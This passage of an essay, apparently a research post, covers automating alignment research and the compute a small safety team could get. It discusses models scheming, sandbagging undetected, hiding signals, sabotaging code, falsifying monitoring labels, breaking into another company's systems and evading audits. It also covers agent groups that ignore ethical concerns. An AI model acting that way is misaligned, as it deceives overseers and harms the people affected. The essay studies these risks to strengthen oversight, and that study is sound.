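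Joshua Clymer was more hopeful in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025), which answers an objection he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of plans to automate alignment research. They argue that if people don't know how to do the research, an AI trained on human grades will repeat their mistakes in plausible "slop". Having people grade the research instead of writing it may not help much, since they often can't tell which side of an expert debate is right.

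Clymer proposes grading how agents change their minds. Developers would give them research questions that the graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. The graders would check whether an agent responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and let them debate a question such as whether to deploy a model. People would only need to recognise good steps towards the right answer, without knowing it in advance.

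Under the proposal, the agents only have to reach better conclusions than people would reach without them. To check this, developers could keep everything after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents forecast later events well and rediscover important results. This test is the strongest part of the proposal because the answers don't depend on the graders' opinion of the reasoning. It would work better in fields with settled results than in alignment, where experts still disagree about what the research since 2020 has shown. Past results also can't show whether the agents would correctly judge a model more capable than people.

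The plan also fails if the agents start out seriously misaligned, as Clymer says. He hopes that agents that mostly try to do their job would notice their alignment slipping and correct or report it. Commenters thought this was optimistic. One pointed out that slop is worse than bad work because it is hard to tell from good work, and that training agents to look like careful reasoners wouldn't necessarily make them reason carefully. Clymer replied that agents trained to find subtle mistakes would find them to the extent that people can. That is a reasonable answer for work at the human level, but it doesn't help with mistakes that people can't recognise.

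Another exchange under the post informally raised the same issue as the ten papers. One commenter guessed that doing a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning safety research very well could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The reply was that this 90% reduction could not be right, because many of the methods would succeed or fail together.

Geoffrey Irving, the last of the paper's four authors, has distrusted generalisation for years, partly because of his own experience. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at Google DeepMind. The developers had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also taught it to write poetry, its factual answers remained inoffensive, but it wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models probably generalise better, but he doesn't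 think anyone should depend on this when models pass human ability.

Anthropic's April experiment is a partial test of this remedy, because its stronger model had to learn more than its weaker teacher knew. The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. The researchers could see where the methods failed because they had correct labels to check against. A team training agents to judge whether a superhuman model is scheming would have no such labels.

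### Dividing the judgement into smaller ones

The other remedy is to improve the judgement itself through scalable oversight. Better interfaces and structured discussion among reviewers would help a little, but Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to remain too limited. More ambitious methods divide a hard question into parts that people can judge. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and narrow their dispute until a person has to decide only one step.

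Some of the parts will still be fuzzy. Someone assessing the next model might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model is to a large one. Experts can disagree about this as much as about the original question. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to answer than the whole, but nobody yet knows whether this is true of alignment research.

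Combining the parts is harder still. Debate works best for a chain of logical steps, where one false step refutes the conclusion. A safety assessment consists of probabilities that depend on one another, like those in the ten papers, and no existing method combines them satisfactorily. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. A network would have given the right answer for the ten papers if someone had thought to include the shared theory.

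Debate can also fail on a single question. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. The dishonest debater could win by making a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that the argument was wrong somewhere, and the dishonest one could demand to know where. Barnes had fixed several earlier weaknesses in the method, but not this one, and Irving said there is still no good solution.

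He also said that current models can debate this way for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can argue for hours. Researchers can therefore learn little from today's experiments about debates between much more capable systems. Leike reports that his colleagues at Anthropic also made little progress on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on it. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, and so can't be used to test whether the methods work.

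Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of test for which answers are available. Researchers could measure how much a method helps non-experts with questions that otherwise only experts can judge. They could also use finished research projects too recent for the agents to have seen in training. Both would show whether a method improves judgement up to the level of the best experts. Relying on a method beyond that level would still require some trust that it generalises.

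### Keeping the evidence small and varied

A small team can't wait for either remedy to mature, but it can organise its research to make the final judgement easier. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one agent compress a large body of research into a few new experiments. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The accuracy of its predictions shows how good the summary is. Ten people could never read 500 papers, but they could study five experiments closely. The summary would preserve any error that runs through all the papers, so the team would still have to check the experiments for shared assumptions.

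Irving and others founded Resolution in 2026 partly to supply a different kind of evidence. The non-profit plans to automate mathematical theory alongside experiments, so that each can expose false progress in the other. A proof and an experiment usually go wrong for different reasons, so they are more valuable together than two experiments of the same type. Resolution's founders also suggest having a model check its work against a model from another family. But they expect to prove things only about simplified systems. They also say the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe give reason to doubt that automation will work in time, even if no agent is scheming. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, so a team of ten could not copy its programme but could use its published results.

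The team could also measure how well its review works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking one group of agents to hide errors in a collection of papers while reviewers, helped by other agents, try to find them. If the agents hide 20 errors and the reviewers find 14, the review misses about 30% of errors of that kind. The team should then be less confident in any assessment based on papers that passed the same review. The true miss rate could be higher, because agents can only plant errors they recognise, and the most dangerous errors may be those that neither the agents nor the reviewers would recognise.

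## Relying on the systems under study

The agents that plant errors and summarise papers in these proposals may be closely related to the model the team wants to assess. When the team uses the company's current model, N, to show that its successor, N+1, is safe, the evidence is only as good as the team's grounds for trusting N. If those grounds came from research by model N−1, the same doubt applies to N−1, and so on back to a model that people assessed without AI help.

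A simplified case shows how much this limits the evidence. Suppose there is a chance *s* that N is scheming, in which case N+1 will scheme too and N will report that it is safe. If N is honest, it makes no mistakes, and there is a chance *c* that it finds N+1 safe. Once N has reported that N+1 is safe,

P(N+1 is scheming) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*)

With *s* at 5% and *c* at 80%, the risk is about 6.2%, higher than the original 5% because an honest N would sometimes have found a problem, while a scheming N never reports one. More experiments by N would not lower the figure, since a scheming N would report clean results from those too. Reducing *s* to 1% would bring the risk down to about 1.2%, but that requires evidence that doesn't depend on N. These figures are pessimistic, because a real scheming agent might fail to corrupt its successor or get caught.

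### Scheming, shared blind spots and weaker safety work

N could give the team bad evidence because it is scheming. It might then sabotage experiments, withhold good ideas, or approve a successor that shares its hidden objective. To guard against this, the team has to find out what N is trying to do or check its work closely enough to catch sabotage.

Even an honest N can share the blind spots of the model it studies. Suppose both models learned from similar data that an upbeat summary of a failed experiment counts as honest reporting. N writes an honesty test that doesn't cover such summaries, and N+1 passes. An investigation of N's motives would find nothing wrong, because N hasn't deceived anyone.

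N may also be worse at safety research than at the company's other work. Carlsmith points out that developers have few examples of good alignment research to train on and few experts to grade more. One commenter on his essay thought capability research might be inherently easier to automate, since it has more objective measures of success. If so, no amount of effort on alignment would remove the difference. N would then speed up work on building N+1 more than work on making N+1 safe, and the team would fall further behind with each model.

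Models can hold back on research without AI monitors noticing, as Anthropic found in March 2025. Poor results could therefore mean that a model can't do better or that it is holding back. Carlsmith treats it as an open hypothesis that AIs can't hold back on tasks whose results people can check.

### From Agent 0 to its successors

A plan to align a superintelligence with the help of AI has to start with some first agent. Bowkis and colleagues set out the steps:

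1. People build Agent 0, which can do experimental alignment research, and confirm that it is not scheming.
2. Agent 0 and the human researchers study Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2.
4. The cycle repeats, and people do a smaller share of the research each time.

The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that aligning it is within its predecessor's abilities.

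If Agent 0 is scheming, it can falsify the evidence about Agent 1, and later agents may keep using the tests and code it wrote. It may also write training data. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that a model can become misaligned by training on aligned reasoning from a misaligned model. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with such data.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Agent 0 is scheming, and a 2% chance at each later step that the team wrongly approves a scheming successor. If nobody ever discovers a mistake, the chance that at least one agent up to Agent 5 is scheming is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98⁵, or about 14%. About a third of that comes from the initial 5%.

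Later agents could discover some mistakes. An honest Agent 3 with better judgement might notice a flaw in a test that Agent 1 designed. But if Agent 3 has inherited a hidden objective from Agent 0, it has good reason to leave the flaw alone. The team should therefore spend more of its own time on Agent 0 than on any later agent. Agent 0 is also the least capable, so its work is the easiest for people to follow.

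### Grounds for trusting the first agent

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from April 2025, describes how developers might justify trusting such an agent without a deep theory of alignment. They would build about half a dozen largely independent checks, including examining the model's internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model after release. If a check found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. The essay predicts that no agent of roughly human-expert ability could evade all the checks at once.

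Repeated use weakens the checks, because developers may end up selecting a model that is good at passing them. Suppose each training attempt has a chance *a* of producing an aligned model, and a chance *b* of producing a misaligned one that passes every check. If the developers stop at the first model that passes, the chance that it is misaligned is *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 50% and *b* is 1%, that chance is about 2%, and they need two attempts on average. If *a* is 5% instead, the chance rises to about 17%, and they need about 17 attempts. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

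Anthropic thinks that with excellent versions of all the checks, developers might repeat this process thousands of times without doing much damage. With only two or three checks, which is what a small team is more likely to have, the process could fail after a handful of repetitions.

The essay also recommends testing the checks themselves. Researchers who know all the checks would try to build a misaligned model that still passes them. If they succeeded, they would expose a weakness, but failing would be only indirect evidence of safety, because they could not try every possible misaligned model. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hides its intentions would be harder to catch. Even the full set of checks is meant only for early agents. Once models are much better than people at reasoning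 about AI safety, they might find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of safely automating alignment research, provided they meet three conditions. They must be able to evaluate the research, including the parts they can't test by experiment or check with formal methods. They must prevent scheming, or get safe, expert-level research even from scheming AIs. And they must supply enough time, data, compute and staff. He considers failure on any of these worryingly plausible.

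People can evaluate research by examining the result, the process that produced it, or both. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented all that. A superintelligent suspect could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, researchers who review a colleague's paper assume that the colleague was trying to do good work. They have less reason to assume this about N, so they need to check its results more carefully.

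Carlsmith answers the circularity by beginning with research that people can check. He separates empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level automated researcher mainly requires the empirical kind. This researcher could then help automate the conceptual kind, much as developers could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves. If building the first automated researcher required a lot of AI help with conceptual work, that help would have to come from another system.

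The weak point in Carlsmith's approach is the decision to trust this first automated researcher. Carlsmith accepts that the safety case for it is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think people do this badly. The approach reduces the circularity, but it still depends on at least one judgement that no experiment can confirm.

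Carlsmith thinks scheming may not arise in the first agents capable of the work, or that researchers may detect and prevent it. Failing that, they could use scheming agents only for research that people can check very thoroughly, while blocking other dangerous actions and preventing the agents from holding back. He finds this option frightening, and would use it only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming.

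Meeting these conditions would not be enough to justify the handoff in Greenblatt's Plan D. People could still be supervising the automated research and stepping in when they found a problem, but Carlsmith calls the arrangement a handoff only when people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good.

### Clymer's two conditions

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Clymer says a company has passed the buck to AI once agents do most of its AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do as much as 5,000 people working eight-hour days, and the person who approves the results does so without really reviewing them.

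Clymer asks only whether a handoff would be safer than continued human oversight. His capability condition requires the agents to be better than the people they replace at everything the job involves, including noticing where they might be wrong. Developers could check this by working with the agents for several months and by testing them on held-back research, as in Clymer's training proposal. His trust condition requires the agents to be about as safe as they appear, and to remain so until the job is done. He expects trust to be harder to verify than capability.

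Clymer describes four arguments for trust that developers could combine. The agents may be roughly aligned and able to keep one another aligned. They may monitor each other so closely that none can do serious harm unless others join in. They may already have done so much supervised research on the handover decision that further human work would hardly change the answer. Or they may have incentives to behave, such as rewards for reporting misconduct by other agents. Clymer would much rather rely on alignment, and treats mutual monitoring as extra protection.

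The argument from alignment assumes that agents that behave well in tests, and are not faking it, will continue to behave well in a similar job. But the job might amount to years of research, and no practical test resembles that. Clymer suggests having the agents extend the tests as their tasks become harder. If each step is small, they might correct any drift in their alignment before it grows. He doesn't know whether alignment works like this, but argues that capable agents could find out as well as people could.

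The agents must also be varied enough that they don't all go wrong together. If they are all copies of one model, a single persuasive bad idea could change the values of every copy, whereas a person might notice it spreading. This is a problem for the setup in Anthropic's 2026 experiments, where all the researcher agents in a run used the same Claude model.

In the discussion under Clymer's post, participants considered an agent that does six-month tasks safely but plans to defect when asked to create its successor. Its record would look perfect until then. One participant replied that researchers might be able to detect the plan in the agent's thoughts, and that this is at least easier than predicting how an agent will behave in a completely new situation. That may be true, but the handoff would then depend on methods for detecting hidden intentions.

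Clymer's relative standard is also less reassuring for a small team, because ten overworked people provide weak oversight, and agents could improve on it while remaining quite dangerous. Clymer explicitly leaves the absolute level of risk aside, but the team has to consider it because it may also have to advise the company on whether to delay the next model.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

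In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tried a small version of one step in the bootstrap. In most of their experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired small open models, but in this one they asked the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

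Sonnet 5 worked on all ten alignment failures together. It could create training data but could not change the training method. The scores came from Petri, with the same limits on refusals and suspicion of tests as in the week-long runs on larger open models.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, from simple templates and public datasets, and reached an audit score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Published training recipes for open models used far more data. Tülu 3, for example, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, but these recipes were designed to do more than repair ten known failures.

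The result is encouraging evidence that agents are capable enough for safety work, at least for failures that an audit can score. Sixty hours is also short enough to fit into the last months before a release. Because the data came from templates and public sources, Sonnet 5 probably had little opportunity to pass on its own hidden traits.

The experiment tells the team much less about scheming or shared blind spots, because a Petri audit also uses AI models to measure the results. In the main August experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. A team that used the same arrangement here would rely on Claude models to write the training data, conduct the audit and mark the results for another Claude model. If they all overlooked the same kind of dishonesty, the score could rise while the dishonesty remained. A scheming model would also try to do well in the audit, whatever its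 training had changed.

Petri was also no longer an independent test, since Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, and 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Before relying on this result, a team should test the final model with a different kind of audit and have people read some of the conversations.

### When trustworthy agents work in groups

The team may have good grounds for trusting one copy of N, but it will usually run many copies together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether agents behave as well in groups as they do alone. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups of agents running on the same model. Ten were consulting jobs inspired by cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. In each task, a business goal conflicted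 with ethical behaviour.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer lending. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because it considered this predatory, and suggested financial health programmes. The group proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group scored 0.8 and 0.35.

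Single agents refused tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals shrank the gap by only about 22%, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a 1-to-7 scale. AI models graded the consulting proposals, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of them blind, and found the same gap. The software projects didn't need a judge. In one, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget, and the researchers counted the cases it missed.

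The groups did worse partly because agents with narrow jobs lost sight of the overall ethical question. Some agents also ignored emails from others that raised ethical concerns, or left them out of later conversations. Simple review steps did not close the gap.

None of the tasks was alignment research, but groups of research agents also divide up their work. If one agent doubts that the measure is valid and the others stop listening to it, the people in charge may never hear about the doubt. The problem varies between models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, showed much smaller gaps on the consulting tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group may lack safety properties that each member has, such as being easy to monitor. A team should therefore audit the whole group of agents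 it plans to use, with the same roles and communication channels.

### Looking for early signs of failure

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests a blind version of the planted-error test that Bowkis and colleagues propose. AI safety researchers would receive faulty research, or a faulty model, without being told it was faulty. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they are unlikely to find subtle ones. The proposal is meant to address complacency, because a handover to agents of roughly human ability may seem to go well at first and leave little margin for error if it later fails.

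The author now thinks the proposed experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might. The closest existing work is an exercise in which several teams examined a model that researchers had deliberately tampered with.

A small safety team could test its own review process by having one member insert a flawed result into the review queue each week and record whether the others catch it. Twenty weeks would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, but a rise after the team switched to a more capable agent would be a useful warning. A person should create the flaws, because a scheming agent could choose ones that are easy to find.

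### Other models, and results that need little trust

The table shows which problems each safeguard could reduce.

| Safeguard | Scheming by N | Shared blind spots | Weaker safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent audits of N | Yes | Partly | No |
| An older model checks N's work | Yes | Very little | No |
| Another developer's model checks N's work | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| People check the result itself | Yes, except for withheld work | If they think of the right test | Yes |
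| Hidden flaws in the review queue | Shows what reviewers miss | Shows what reviewers miss | Shows what reviewers miss |

An older model is less able to scheme successfully, and the team has had longer to observe it. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were actively scheming. But an older model may not understand N's work well enough to find a subtle error, and if it comes from the same developer, it probably learned from much of the same data. Older models are therefore more useful for simple jobs. For example, Clymer suggests having weak, trusted models reword the messages agents send one another, so that hidden signals are harder to pass.

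A model from another developer is less likely to have the same blind spots. Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models in 2025, but a small team has too little influence to arrange such an exchange. Its company also may not let a rival see an unreleased model. The team could instead run another developer's open model on its own chips, but it would have to test that model too. In July 2026, Anthropic described cases where leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

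Some results need very little trust in the agent that produced them. A program can check a formal proof, and a person can rerun an experiment. If N finds a question that makes N+1 lie, anyone can ask N+1 the question and read the answer. But if N reports that it searched for dishonesty and found none, the value of the report depends on how well N searched. An overall safety assessment relies heavily on such reports.

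The team can test how well N searches by giving it models with known faults. In March 2026, Anthropic released 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. If N finds most of these behaviours, its failure to find any in N+1 is stronger evidence that N+1 has none. The test is least useful if N is scheming, because N might search the test models carefully and its own successor less carefully.

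Checking results without trusting N also takes people's time. *Automation collapse* argues that if people validate automated alignment research by empirical testing, they still have to do the safety assurance themselves, with about as much work as for methods that people wrote. So agents might give a small team many more methods to choose from without much reducing the work of showing that the chosen one is safe.

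## How much compute the team would get and what it buys

Independent audits, second opinions from other models and tests on planted faults all use compute that the company could use for something else. Estimates in *Ten people on the inside* and the comments below it of how much ten people could get range from 0.3% of the company's compute to Shlegeris's figure of 3%.

### From 3% down to 0.3%

Based on headcount, a team of ten at a company with about 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of the compute. Greenblatt gave this as the naive answer, but he had already persuaded Shlegeris to go higher. He thought the team could get more than 1% because some of its plans would look reasonable even to colleagues who don't worry about misalignment. His examples were monitoring how the company uses its own models, fine-tuning a model to give forecasts and advice, and using models for safety research.

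The commenter with experience at Google, whom others in the thread call Rohin, also started from 1% but then went down to perhaps 0.3%. One reason was that the ten are not a capabilities team that needs a lot of compute. The other was that their work should be less useful to the company than its other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it. For ten unusually good people he would guess about 1%, and he thought 3% unlikely even then. The number wasn't crucial to him, because he believes people can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

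These figures are for ten people. Thirty people among 1,000 researchers would get 3% by headcount alone, and 0.9% after Rohin's discount.

Another commenter suggested taking 3% of a company's estimated compute spending and asking whether a company in a hurry would give that much to people working on a topic it doesn't care about. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Three percent of that is about $490 million a year, or $49 million for each of the ten people on the team. A reluctant company seems unlikely to agree to that.

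### What became of the 20% pledge

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That sounds far more generous than any of these estimates, but it didn't include compute secured later, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

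OpenAI's computing capacity also grew very quickly after it made the promise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 capacity is about 21,000 H100s, or 1.2% of the 2025 capacity. Five percent is about 5,200, or 0.3%. So if the pledge meant 5% a year, it would have given the team about as many chips as Rohin's estimate gives ten people at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received.

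Kahn's sources said the team got much less compute than promised, allocated from the normal budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between these reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The team did publish a paper on weak models supervising stronger ones, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, the team's influential co-leader, voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

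OpenAI later told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement said that many teams would contribute, but it also called the new team the company's main bet in basic research. Kahn doesn't report how much compute the team received, so we can't use this case to choose between 0.3% and 1%, but it does make 3% look optimistic for a team with less support.

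Getting compute at OpenAI does not seem to have become easier for small teams since then. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to validate their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term research still gets most of the compute and includes hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves. A safety team would at least be working on language models, so it would be better placed than the neglected image and video teams. But it would still have to explain to executives why its experiments should get chips that could be used to improve ChatGPT.

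The best recent evidence for Greenblatt's side comes from monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% comes on top of the inference (the running of trained models) that OpenAI monitors. It therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the company's chips now go to safety. Detectors that use little compute read the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents.

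Even so, if the monitored work took a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would take 2%, more than ten people would get under either Rohin's figure or the headcount argument. OpenAI accepted this overhead after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A small team might therefore get compute more easily by offering to run a monitoring system than by asking for a research budget, and it could learn a lot from the logs. For research alone, 0.3% to 1% seems a more sensible range to plan for.

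### From a share to a number of agents

The number of agents that a share can keep running all year is

agents = (share × yearly research compute) / (8,760 hours × cost per agent-hour)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which would put research at about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion. The true figure may be somewhat higher. According to leaked accounts described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing.

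Anthropic's April experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour, including the chips for training. The August figure of $4 covers only the use of the Claude model.

| Share of research compute | Yearly budget | Agents at $22 an hour | Agents at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $24 million | 125 | 685 |
| 1% | $80 million | 415 | 2,280 |
| 3% | $240 million | 1,245 | 6,850 |

Shlegeris meant a share of all the company's compute, which would double these numbers. Research compute seems a fairer basis, because the headcount argument compares the ten with other researchers and because the company will be reluctant to take chips from paying users.

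The budget also depends on the company and the year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which Epoch AI counts as its research compute, so the same share would buy about half as much there. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as before, the numbers in the table triple. At 0.3% and the higher hourly cost, the team could then run about 64 agents on Anthropic's 2025 budget or about 390 on OpenAI's 2026 budget. Even 64 agents would be about six for each person on a team of ten, working day and night.

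### Small experiments are cheap

Compute isn't the main limit on the team for experiments like those in August, although the table makes it look that way. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid for H100-level computing in 2024, that adds $150. The run costs about $1,100, not counting the AI monitors and the scoring.

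A team that did one such run every week would spend less than $60,000 a year on agents and training, or about 0.25% of the smallest budget in the table. Even if monitoring and scoring tripled the cost, the team would run out of human review time long before it ran out of money.

When the experiments use larger models, the chips cost more than the agents. In the week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents had eight chips each. At the same prices, the agents in one run cost about $8,000 and the chips about $32,000. The agents were a fifth of the total, whereas they account for most of it when the experiment uses a tiny model. A team therefore can't tell how many agents it can afford until it knows which models its agents will train.

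### Access to the newest internal model

The team can rent chips anywhere and pay to use any released model, but some of the most important experiments need an unreleased model, which only the company can let it use. The team may well run into this limit before it uses up its compute budget.

The access the team needs depends on the work. An audit only requires sending the model messages and reading its answers. Looking for hidden intentions requires seeing the activity inside the model. Testing a repair requires a copy that the team is allowed to retrain, enough chips to hold it, and probably help from the people who run the training system. A company could easily let the team talk to the model but refuse the rest.

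Audits may be fairly easy to arrange, since employees will want to use the new model in their daily work as soon as they can. Retraining is a much bigger request. The copy to be retrained contains the company's most valuable secrets, and the training staff are busiest in the months before a release, when the team most needs them. The April method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4 shows why the team can't skip retraining. The encouraging trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early Claude Opus 4.8 was possible only because Anthropic let researchers retrain an unfinished model.

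When the team gets access to the model also matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research in sandboxed environments, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment. If a small team first gets access at internal deployment, most of the training is already over and colleagues have started to rely on the model, so a fix that would have been minor a month earlier may delay the release.

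The team also wants the newest model as a research assistant. If the capabilities researchers use agents running on the new model while the safety team has to use the last released one, a larger budget only partly makes up for the difference. More copies of a weaker agent can try more methods, but they may all miss an idea or an error that a better agent would notice.

Companies can grant sensitive access when their leaders want to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on publication and on settling disputes. A safety team at a company with such a programme has a good argument for getting at least as much access as the outside assessors.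 Shlegeris's company probably has no outside assessors, but its ten employees could still propose the same kind of secure environment for themselves.

### Long tests and large models

If the company does allow full access, the team can study the model it is actually worried about, but $24 million no longer buys much.

If an agent falsifies its results in one of every hundred day-long tasks, the team needs about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Those tasks take 7,200 hours, which would cost about $29,000 at $4 an hour. Testing 150 repair methods this way would cost $4.3 million, compared with about $1,100 for a whole run of the August experiment. The smallest budget in the table would pay for five such rounds of testing a year, with nothing left for training.

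The team would screen the methods with short tasks and use the long ones only for the best ten, which would cost about $290,000. This saves money only if results on the short tasks predict results on the long ones. The short tasks might predict nothing about a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for many hours, and the screening would then be as likely to discard good methods as bad ones.

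Long tests also take time, which more money can only partly reduce. The team can finish 300 day-long tasks in one day if it runs 300 copies of the newest model at once. With 20 copies it needs 15 days, and the release may be only a few weeks away.

Retraining varies widely in cost. Sonnet 5's best repair of the early Opus 4.8 needed little training data, so a small team could plausibly pay for several such attempts. Going back to a much earlier stage of training can cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. The ten could not repeat runs on that scale with $24 million, or even $240 million. If they found a fault that only a fresh start could remove, the company would have to agree to pay for the new run.

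In the same estimate, the other 90% went to experiments, the production of training data and other research. The ten are therefore competing for chips with hundreds of colleagues who also have experiments to run.

### When everyone wants agents

That competition is likely to get worse as agents improve. OpenAI's costs for running its models rose fourfold in 2025, according to a report by The Information cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). This figure covers all the company's inference, so it doesn't show how much its own researchers used. But a researcher who goes from running one experiment at a time to directing twenty agents needs more chips for both the agents and the experiments.

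The cost of an agent-hour also depends on whether the company has spare chips. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was about 40%, by the figures Epoch AI uses. If that margin applies to the agents in the August experiment, an hour that sells for $4 costs the company about $2.40 to provide. The company could charge the safety team this lower price when it has idle chips, and the team's budget would buy two thirds more agent-hours. If every chip is in use, giving the team an agent means turning away a customer who would have paid $4, or taking an agent from a researcher who is building the next model.

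Safety rules can raise the cost further. Xataka reports that OpenAI monitors all inference by its Astra model. If the safety team used a model monitored this way and had to pay the extra 20% for monitoring from its own budget, $24 million would run about 570 agents at the August price instead of 685.

The team may lose influence even as research compute grows. If it triples and the team's share falls from 1% to a third of a percent, the team's budget stays the same while its colleagues' budget triples. The team can do as much research as before, but it has to keep up with three times as much work on new models.

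Rohin's second argument would then be stronger. As long as the company mainly needs people, a few safety researchers take little away from its other work. Once it can turn extra compute directly into research on better models, every chip they use could obviously go to that research instead. The headcount argument also gets weaker, because when agents do most of the research, a team's headcount no longer indicates how much compute it can use. A team that wants a guaranteed share should probably ask for it before this happens, and should define it as a percentage of current compute, recalculated every quarter. The Superalignment pledge left out both points. A definition wouldn't prevent the company from breaking its promise, but it would let the team tell if that had happened.

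### What people outside can hand over

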